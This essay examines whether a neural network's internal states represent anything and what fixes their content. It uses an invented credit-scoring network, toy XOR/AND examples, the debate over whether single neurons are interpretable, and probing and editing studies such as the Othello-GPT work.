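# What a neural network's internal states represent, and whether its design, training or use decides it

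## Networks, representations and what a content-level explanation would say

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many steps of simple arithmetic. Such networks label photographs, translate text, write software and score loan applications. A training procedure adjusts the numbers used in this arithmetic until the outputs are good enough, so nobody writes down the rules the network follows. The network produces many intermediate numbers between input and output. Engineers commonly call these "representations", as though patterns among them stood for things such as an edge in a picture, the subject of a sentence or a borrower's income. Computer scientists and philosophers of mind and language both ask whether the patterns do stand for such things, and what would make that true.

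In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrate the problem with an invented bank customer, Lucie. She applies online for a mortgage, providing her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts. Within minutes she is refused because her credit score is 550, which is considered very poor. A neural network named SmartCredit calculated the score, and no human was directly involved in the decision. Lucie asks what the 550 means, what makes it mean that, and which meaningful considerations led to it, such as her income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank's staff readily answer the first question by saying that the score measures how creditworthy she is. For the other two, they can only show her the network's workings.

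### From the form to the score

Everything the bank knows about Lucie enters SmartCredit as a list of about 100,000 whole numbers. One is her number of Twitter followers, and another is the number of times she has liked commercial posts on Facebook. The numbers pass through 10 layers of 128 units each. A unit (often called a "neuron", though it has little in common with a brain cell) combines numbers from the previous layer and outputs a result. Cappelen and Dever's units output lists of numbers, while most real ones output a single number, but the principle is the same.

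Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output affects the other. If two units in the first layer output 4 and 10, a second-layer unit that connects to them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10, or 4.6, most of it from the first unit. A neighbouring unit with the weights reversed receives 9.4. Each then applies a fixed operation to its sum, such as replacing a negative number with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so there are 128 × 128 connections between each of the nine pairs of neighbouring layers, or 147,456 weights in total, which Cappelen and Dever round to 150,000. The last layer outputs a number between 1 and 1,000.

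Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so is the score. The programmers have a database of millions of old credit cases, each with a person's full history and the score a human assessor gave. They feed in one history and compare the network's score with the assessor's, which might be 640 and 580. The program calculates an error from the difference, then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the error smaller. It adjusts the weights slightly in that direction and moves on to the next case. Each correction makes little difference, but after a very large number of them the network's scores are close to what the assessors would have given. Nobody specifies at any point what the units in the middle of the network should represent.

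A network's architecture is its fixed design, meaning the layers, the connections and the kind of arithmetic each unit does. The programmers choose it before training, and training sets the weights. An activation is the number a unit produces, or the list of numbers a layer produces, for one particular input. If Lucie's neighbour applies the next morning, the architecture and the weights will be the same as they were for Lucie, but nearly every activation may be different. If the programmers had trained the same architecture on other data, the weights would have been different. Cappelen and Dever note that the finished program might then have judged people's political affiliation or picked out their favourite films.

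An intermediate state is a pattern of activations somewhere between a network's input and its output. Lucie asks about one of these. She points to a unit in the middle of the network, reads off the first number in its output, 13,483, and asks what it means about her. At first the staff reply that it means nothing, because no single point in the network means anything in particular and only the network as a whole yields a verdict. Someone reading a short program that tests for prime numbers could follow the steps and see what each was for, but someone looking inside the network finds only more numbers.

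### Vehicle, content and mistake

Most engineers would readily call the pattern that includes 13,483 a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the engineering sense of the word as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. That sense is useful but easy to satisfy. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that people in machine learning now use the word so freely that it no longer picks out anything of theoretical interest, since any causal intermediate between input and output qualifies. By that standard 13,483 is certainly part of a representation, but Lucie learns nothing from this.

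Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be one unit's activation or a pattern across a whole layer, and the content might be a curve, a dog's head or a low income. Researchers often don't distinguish the two when they use the word "feature", which sometimes means a thing inside the network and sometimes a property of the picture it is processing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that the distinction divides what seemed to be one line of research into two. For example, researchers could look for the part of SmartCredit that varies with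 applicants' incomes, and separately ask whether that part represents income or something that merely tends to go with it.

Anything that has content can be wrong. Cappelen and Dever contrast a sock with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The sentence is true if the tower is in Paris and false if it is not, but the sock can't be right or wrong because it isn't about anything. Perceptions can be wrong too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a person glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The vehicle is a state of the person's brain, its content is *cat*, and it is aimed at the paper. The state misrepresents the paper only because its content is *cat* and not *cat or windblown paper*.

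Explaining content in terms of information alone leaves no room for misrepresentation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition of explaining representation this way, on which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so information cannot be false. A looser, statistical notion, on which a state carries information about whatever it reliably varies with, does not explain misrepresentation either. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, yet they seem to misrepresent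 it, and the mistake cannot be detected by measuring information alone.

The same problem arises in SmartCredit. Suppose a unit runs high for applicants with low incomes, and also for a few who left the income box blank. It might represent *low income* and be mistaken about the blank forms, or it might represent *low income or blank form*. If its content is simply whatever makes it run high, the second reading is correct, and any other apparent error would become part of its content in the same way. The unit could then never be wrong, so it would represent nothing, because there would be no particular way the world had to be for it to be right. Calling it a representation would tell Lucie only that it ran high because of one of the things that make it run high, which is true of every unit in the network. Landau and Keren give the standard version of this puzzle, which the philosopher Jerry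 Fodor named the disjunction problem. A horse in poor light sets off the state that dogs usually set off, and something has to make that state represent dogs rather than dogs or horses in poor light.

Accounts differ on whether the definition of representation should require that a state could misrepresent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A state represents a property in a given task if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to do the task, and if the state could misrepresent the property. Yetman keeps versions of the first two and leaves out the third. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly will serve a driver who stays on the highways, so Yetman argues that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure and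 need not be part of a test for representations. That seems right about explanation. But the map is still wrong about the side streets, which it could not be if it had no content. The example therefore counts against including error in the test, but not against the idea that anything with content can be in error.

### Finding out and making so

Lucie's second question was what makes the 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. This is different from asking how anyone could tell that it is one, though people often confuse the two questions. For example, a border guard finds out that a traveller is Norwegian by looking at her passport, but what makes her Norwegian is her parentage or a decision by the authorities, and she would still be Norwegian without the passport.

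Researchers use experiments to find out what a network's internal states represent. They train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property, such as income, from the network's activations, or they change some activations to see how the output changes. Both methods provide evidence of what a state represents. Metasemantics asks a different question, which is what gives a state its content. Williams and colleagues list some candidates for a state inside a network: its relation to the inputs that cause it, the behaviour it leads to, the training examples, or the network's other representations.

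Writing down an interpretation does not answer the second question. Someone could label each of SmartCredit's activation patterns, such as "income" or "late payments", and then work out rigorously how the labelled parts combine. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026), which takes this formal approach to AI systems, states explicitly that such an interpretation neither creates content nor explains why a given assignment is the correct one.

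Still, the two questions are connected. If content depends only on what happens inside SmartCredit, a thorough enough study of its weights and activations should settle what the state with 13,483 in it represents, if it represents anything. If content also depends on the old credit cases, two networks with identical weights might differ in what their states represent, and inspecting the numbers would not reveal the difference. Researchers can run good experiments without a view on what content depends on, but it is much harder for them to say what those experiments have shown about content.

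### What Lucie was asking for

The staff can tell Lucie that one unit produced 13,483, that the weights passed a certain amount of it to the next layer, and that after a very large number of such steps the last layer produced 550. This is a true and complete account of the arithmetic, but Lucie wants an explanation more like "it took her income to be low". A content-level explanation like this one accounts for a network's output by what its states represent, and not only by the arithmetic that produced it. She does not insist that single units have meanings. When the staff cannot explain the 13,483, she asks only what in her history counted against her, and they cannot answer that either. They can show her where her income appears in the input, but they do not know how SmartCredit assessed it.

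The arithmetic already gets to 550 without a content-level explanation, so what would one add? The philosopher William Ramsey holds that calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable causal relay does not, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) takes up this demand. Yetman answers that representations allow more general explanations, using an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder under all sorts of conditions. At the level of nerves and muscles, each set of conditions needs its own explanation, but if the squirrel represents its goal and the places around it, one explanation covers them all. Similarly, two applicants whom the bank turns down for low income may have almost no activations in common, but "the network took their income to be low" explains both decisions. That explanation also gives Lucie something to act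 on, since a pay rise ought to help.

That depends on the explanation being the right one. Suppose the state represents the district Lucie lives in, where incomes are low, rather than her own income. For most applicants the two go together, so the bank's records might fit either explanation about equally well. But an explanation based on income would give Lucie a reason to look for a better job, while one based on district would give her a reason to move and might be awkward for the bank. Cappelen and Dever give her a moral reason for asking as well as a practical one, because understanding the refusal would help her see it as something other than an arbitrary decision.

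### Inside or outside the network

Internalism is the view that facts inside a system fix what its states represent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes the version for people, in which the contents of our attitudes depend only on properties of our bodies, such as our brains. For SmartCredit, the internal facts are its architecture, weights and activations. On this view, two networks that matched in all of these would have the same content, whoever built them and for whatever purpose.

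Externalism is the view that facts about a system's history, surroundings or community also help to determine its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002) states the view for people as the claim that having certain beliefs requires being related to the environment in the right way. Cappelen and Dever are externalists, but they allow that internal states may partly determine content. In Lucie's case, the content might also depend on the human assessors whose scores guided the training, or on the bank that treats the output as a credit score.

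There are four competing views about what, if anything, the intermediate states of a network like this one represent. The first is that researchers with good enough tools can find the content inside the network. The second is that labels, purpose and community determine the content. Cappelen and Dever's theory is of this kind, and it includes anchoring, the way training against labelled cases ties a network's output to a property. The third, teleosemantics, is that content comes from what training selected a state, or the mechanism behind it, to do. The fourth is that the states have no human-readable content, either because they have no content at all or because what they represent matches no concept that people have.

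## Why a network's design and numbers do not show what it is doing

Cappelen and Dever contrast SmartCredit with a short program that tests whether a number is prime. Given 5009, such a program tries dividing it by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on, and prints "prime" if no smaller number above 1 divides it exactly. These steps directly check the definition of a prime number, so anyone who wonders why the program printed "prime" can find the answer in the code.

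SmartCredit has code too, but reading it would not help Lucie. Its programmers specified how to multiply, add and adjust weights, and those instructions are the same whatever the network is learning to judge. SmartCredit's training also started only from the assessors' scores, without a definition of creditworthiness that its steps could follow.

This contrast supports a weak claim and suggests a strong one. The weak claim is that a network's architecture alone does not determine the function it computes, meaning the rule that pairs each input with an output. We can prove this with a network small enough to check by hand. The strong claim is that even all of a network's weights and activations together do not determine what its intermediate states represent. This claim is much more contentious, and an internalist has to reject it.

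### One design, two functions

For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. Both inputs feed two hidden units, which sit between input and output, and these feed a single output unit. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and produces a 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights and thresholds.

Hidden unit 1 fires if x + y exceeds 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. Hidden unit 2 fires if x + y exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Their activations are h1 and h2. If the output unit fires when h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5, the network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), firing when exactly one input is 1. If the weight on h2 is changed from −1 to +1 and the output threshold is raised to 1.5, the output unit fires when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5, and the network computes AND.

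| x | y | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | XOR output | h1 + h2 | AND output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The two networks have the same layers, connections and kind of arithmetic but compute different functions, so architecture does not determine the function. They also have identical hidden activations for every input. Someone who studied only the hidden units could correctly describe one as firing for "at least one" and the other for "both", and still not know which network they belonged to. In the XOR network, h2 cancels h1's effect on the output, while in the AND network it adds to that effect. Anyone who thinks that a state's content depends partly on how the system uses it therefore has to look at both what causes the state and what it affects.

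Architecture still rules some functions out. A network without hidden units cannot compute XOR, whatever its weights. A single output unit with weights v and w and threshold t would have to stay off when both inputs are 0, so t could not be negative. It would have to fire when either input alone is 1, so v and w would each exceed t, and their sum would exceed 2t. But it would also have to stay off when both inputs are 1, so their sum could be no greater than t, which is impossible because 2t is at least t when t is not negative. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied such limits in 1969, and that their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural network research.

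None of this is a problem for an internalist, who never claimed that the architecture alone determines what a network's states represent. Together, the architecture, weights and thresholds determine which numbers the network outputs for any given input, but that leaves open what the numbers represent.

### One mechanism, two readings

The same electronic gate can be read as computing either AND or OR. Suppose its output voltage is high if both of its two inputs are high, and low otherwise. An engineer who uses high voltage for "true" and low for "false" has an AND gate, while one who uses the reverse has an OR gate. For example, if one input is high and the other low, the output is low. The first engineer reads this as true and false giving false, as AND requires, and the second reads it as false and true giving true, as OR requires. The other input combinations also fit both readings, so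 no measurement of the voltages could show that either engineer was wrong.

The same reversal works on the small networks above. If we read every 1 as "false" and every 0 as "true", the AND network computes OR, and the XOR network computes whether its two inputs match.

Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Oron Shagrir describes a device whose physical states can also be grouped in more than one way. Its voltages can be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The device is an AND gate if medium is grouped with low, and an OR gate if medium is grouped with high. This example is closer to real networks, whose units mostly produce numbers on a continuous scale, with no mark where "low income" stops. Shagrir concludes that content helps determine which computation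 a device performs. If he is right, we cannot derive the content from the computation.

One critic, Gualtiero Piccinini, appeals to the larger system that contains the device in *Computation without Representation* (2008). If the gate controls a safe door that must stay shut unless two keys turn, its wiring to the locks and the door shows what the gate is for, and Piccinini sees no need to bring in content. Another critic, Joe Dewhurst, denies in *Individuation Without Representation* (2018) that there are two computations to choose between. On his view, the computation is the one fixed way the device treats two kinds of voltage, and "AND" and "OR" are descriptions that its users add.

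Both replies may well successfully defend the idea that a device performs one definite computation, but they are little help to anyone who hopes to find content in the numbers. Piccinini's reply relies on facts outside the gate. Dewhurst's keeps the computation definite by leaving out the difference between AND and OR, and a computation defined without that difference can hardly distinguish "her income is low" from "her income is not low".

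The gate motivates the strong claim but does not establish it, partly because networks are much larger. A gate has so few parts that reversing every reading still leaves a sensible device, whereas a network with thousands of interacting units might allow only one reading that makes sense of all of them. Researchers have tested this possibility by looking for several valid interpretations of a single network.

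The other reason is that nobody is free to reverse SmartCredit's inputs. The number from the income box is Lucie's income because the bank put it there. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that a network's input and output layers represent things in the world, such as a height in centimetres or a weight in kilograms, because people take their values to denote those things. The bank's conventions therefore rule out wholesale reversal by fixing what SmartCredit's inputs and outputs mean, which the numbers alone do not do. What the units in between represent may still be open. A unit that runs high for low incomes and blank forms allows both of its earlier readings even when everyone agrees what the income box means.

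The prime-number program also depends on conventions. The running computer contains only voltages, which count as the number 5009 because engineers decided how voltages stand for digits. The program is easy to interpret largely because the people who wrote it specified what its parts mean.

### Why the weights are hard to read

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, and they say the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Duede agrees that the mathematics is fully open to inspection, but calls networks opaque because nobody can identify the high-level rules by which they turn inputs into outputs, or say how the weights carry out those rules. For example, the bank could show Lucie every number and still be unable to give her a rule. The disagreement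 is mostly over the word "opaque".

Very different lists of weights can describe the same function. If two hidden units in the same layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. A layer of 128 units has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders. A researcher therefore cannot infer a unit's role from its position, and comparing two networks weight by weight is pointless without first working out which units correspond.

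In some parts of a network, the internal numbers can be changed more thoroughly without affecting the output. Suppose one stage produces two numbers, a and b, and the next computes 2a + b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the result is 7. The first stage could instead produce the sum p = a + b and the difference q = a − b, here 4 and 2, and the next stage could compute 1.5p + 0.5q. The result is again 7, and the two versions agree for every a and b. But if a was income, no single number in the second version represents it, because income is now half the sum of p and q.

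This works for any linear stages, meaning stages that only multiply by weights and add. Let W₁ and W₂ be the matrices (tables of weights) for the first and second stages, so that together they apply W₂W₁. If M is any matrix that has an inverse, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because M⁻¹ and M cancel in W₂M⁻¹MW₁. There are infinitely many choices of M, each giving different intermediate numbers.

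This trick usually fails with hidden units, because they do more than multiply and add. If each unit replaces negative numbers with zero, then a = 1 and b = 3 give q = −2, which becomes 0, and the final result is 6 instead of 5. Mixing such units generally changes the function, which gives researchers a reason to examine them individually. Transformers, the usual design for language models, have stages of both kinds. Their layers read from and add to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, where the choice of axes is largely arbitrary. They also have MLP layers, which are built much like SmartCredit's and contain the hidden units that researchers call "neurons".

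Even there, information may be spread over many units. For example, a network might have three units, where the first two fire for dogs, the first and third for cats, and the last two for horses. Each unit fires for two animals, so no unit stands for just one, but the pattern across all three identifies the animal. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of such distributed representations to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Shea (2021) argues in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* that the representations in a deep network are these patterns, not the activity of single units, because training shapes the network to turn patterns in one layer into patterns in the next. On this view, the bank was right to refuse Lucie a meaning for 13,483, but wrong to conclude that only the network as a whole could have one.

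### The dispute over single neurons

For several years, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong place to look for meaning. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard reason, that many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than neurons stores them in overlapping patterns. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the overlapping features, and studied that model instead of the neurons.

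In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He had helped find some of the original examples, but he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. Earlier researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in Inception's last layer. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, between 99 and 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Architecture can apparently make a network much easier to read, even though it may not fix what the network computes.

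Cammarata also examined language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. When a neuron's jobs look unrelated, its training history often connects them. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In other cases, the researchers' tools made the jobs look unrelated. A neuron associated with the Titanic appeared to have unrelated jobs because the software looked only at earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

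Cammarata's colleagues soon published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, between text that made a neuron fire and random text. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

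Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were spread across neurons but still readable. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons were generally related to the fact.

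These results weaken the old view that individual neurons are too tangled to interpret, but they do not rule out distributed coding. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also found that Goodfire's figure for the Qwen model left out a part that is always active. With that part included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 8 percent.

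A mixed neuron does not prove superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including features that don't line up with single neurons. In the earlier example, income stopped lining up with either number once a and b became p and q. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping storage in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the neurons could be free of overlap while the features in the residual stream still need to be separated.

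Other researchers doubt how much has changed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be right, because labeling each neuron does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

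### What readable neurons would settle

If the findings hold up, researchers will often be able to study a network's own parts without first training another model to translate them. This already has practical value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The findings also bear on Duede's 2023 argument that the evidence did not justify a general belief that units and weights stand for individual aspects of the world. There is now much more evidence that many neurons at least respond to recognisable things.

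But a neuron can respond to a thing without representing it, and counting a neuron's jobs requires deciding what counts as one job. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues both say that their labels depend on such decisions. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" when a language model is processing text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by the topics that activate it, but only one if judged by its output. It might represent a name, or the fact that "John" is a likely next word, or one thing in the first case and another in the second. Switching the neuron off would show that it affects the output, but not which of these it represents.

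Lucie would face the same difficulty with a perfectly clean SmartCredit. Even if the bank found one neuron that fired strongly for applicants with low incomes and hardly at all for anyone else, the neuron might be responding to the poor districts where most of them lived. Goodfire's descriptions beat random text, but that is a much easier test than telling apart two explanations that fit almost all the same applicants.

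The bank could look for unusual applicants, such as a surgeon in a poor district, and see whether the neuron fired. Unusual cases also matter because, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, researchers took up interpretability partly to predict what models would do in untried situations. If the neuron fired for the surgeon, the bank would have reason to prefer the reading "poor district". Yet someone could still insist that the neuron represented low income and was wrong about the surgeon, or that it represented something for which people have no word. To rule those readings out, the bank would need a view about what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

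## The view that content can be found inside the network

The bank could not tell whether the imagined neuron represented low income or a poor district. A natural reply is that the bank has not looked hard enough. On this view, SmartCredit already contains an explanation of Lucie's score of 550, somewhere in how activations in one layer produce those in the next, and researchers with good enough tools could recover it.

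In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this view, which they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does by finding the causal steps inside it. According to the hypothesis, this attempt makes sense because trained networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand.

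The argument starts from the success of networks on cases outside their training data. Training data reflect regularities in the world. For example, a pendulum's positions over an hour could fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. A network that had only memorised the table would fail once the hour was up. If a network keeps predicting correctly after that, some part of it probably computes the same thing as the equation, and a researcher who finds that part learns why the network predicts what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of these inner workings the "ur-explanation".

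A researcher's explanation should match the ur-explanation, not just the network's outputs. For example, two explanations correctly predict every output of the small XOR network described earlier. In the first, the network checks whether only x is 1, then whether only y is 1. In the second, it checks whether at least one input is 1 and cancels the result if both are. The hidden units fire for "at least one" and "both", so only the second explanation describes how this network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this property explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful over a given set of inputs to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own.

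This test is demanding, but it only compares predicted activation values with actual ones. Swapping "true" and "false" in an explanation, as with the electronic gate, changes what the network is said to compute but not the activations the explanation predicts. Explanatory faithfulness can therefore show which steps a network follows without showing what those steps are about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an activation pattern a representation only if it also corresponds in some appropriate way to features of the input, and so to the world. They also say that the whole project rests on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise.

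### Probing and intervening

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a middle layer of SmartCredit represents income. It runs several thousand old applications through the network and saves the layer's activations for each one, with a label of "low income" or "not low income" from the applicant's file. It then trains a probe on these pairs, leaving SmartCredit's own weights unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the applicant as "low income" if the total exceeds a threshold.

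Next, the bank tests the probe on applications it wasn't trained on, because a probe can memorise examples just as a network can. If the probe gets most of these right, the layer carries information about income. But the later layers might not use that information, so the bank still has to intervene.

The probe's weights show which changes to the activations would turn its output from "low income" to "not low income". The bank makes those changes while the network processes Lucie's application, leaves her form as it is, and lets the remaining layers run. If the network uses the information as a lender would expect, her score should rise. The bank should write this prediction down beforehand, since almost any large change to the activations will alter the score.

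Even a good probe score can mislead. If postcodes predict income fairly well, a probe could do well just by picking up the postcode. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing each score with two others: a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input predicts the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. What matters is how far up the range the probe gets:

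(probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on small networks that estimate an overall effect from the results of several studies. After a change in the kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less to find, not because the network's representation had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78 percent of the range between them before the change and 82 percent after it.

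### The Othello network

The best-known use of the whole method is early work by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022). In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a network that is tiny by present standards to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

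The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, with 512 activations for each move at every layer. It received only lists of moves, such as A4 or H6, and was never given the rules or shown a board. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square that is empty at the start. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 percent.

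They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent on activations from the network's seventh layer.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes another possible explanation for this success. The activations might hold only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from that record. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 percent of the time on an untrained network, which counts against this explanation because an untrained network also preserves some information about the moves. But the comparison is not conclusive, because training might only have made the record of moves easier to read.

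The interventions are better evidence. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. A researcher then changes the activations until the probe classifies the white disc as black, without changing the list of moves. If the network uses this internal board to predict moves, it should stop predicting that square, unless the move is still legal along another line.

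Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this sort, each changing one square. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. These boards could not have appeared in its training, so memorised responses are unlikely to explain the result. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts results like these as strong evidence that the network computes and uses an internal stand-in for the board.

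Editing one layer had some effect, but Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit over several layers to control the board, because later layers could otherwise restore the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's activations to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" meant a disc belonging to the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75 percent with the old ones.

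This largely removes the worry that the probe worked out the board itself, since a weighted sum is too simple to replay a game of Othello. It also made the interventions simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers, taken from the probe, to the activations at each layer. The network then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

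The change of labels also matters for content. A disc that stays black all game switches between "mine" and "yours" on every turn. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out either description from the other, so both contain the same information about the board. But "mine" and "yours" are much easier to read off the activations and to edit, and this evidence from inside the network is a reason to say that it represents discs that way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a model's variables need not be the ones researchers expect.

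The board representation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses it alongside some shortcut that works when few squares are empty.

Garg has since rechecked the Othello result and three well-known claims, that language models represent geography, truth and facts about their users. Some of the four claims held up when compared with what can be inferred from the input text alone, but the text largely explained others.

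### From games to language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists related studies of chess, checkers and mazes. But unlike most of what people write about, a board game has a small, exact state that a program can calculate.

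Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used inputs closer to ordinary language. They gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the relation word, such as "above", is in the prompt, so the baseline accuracy is already very high by Garg's standard.

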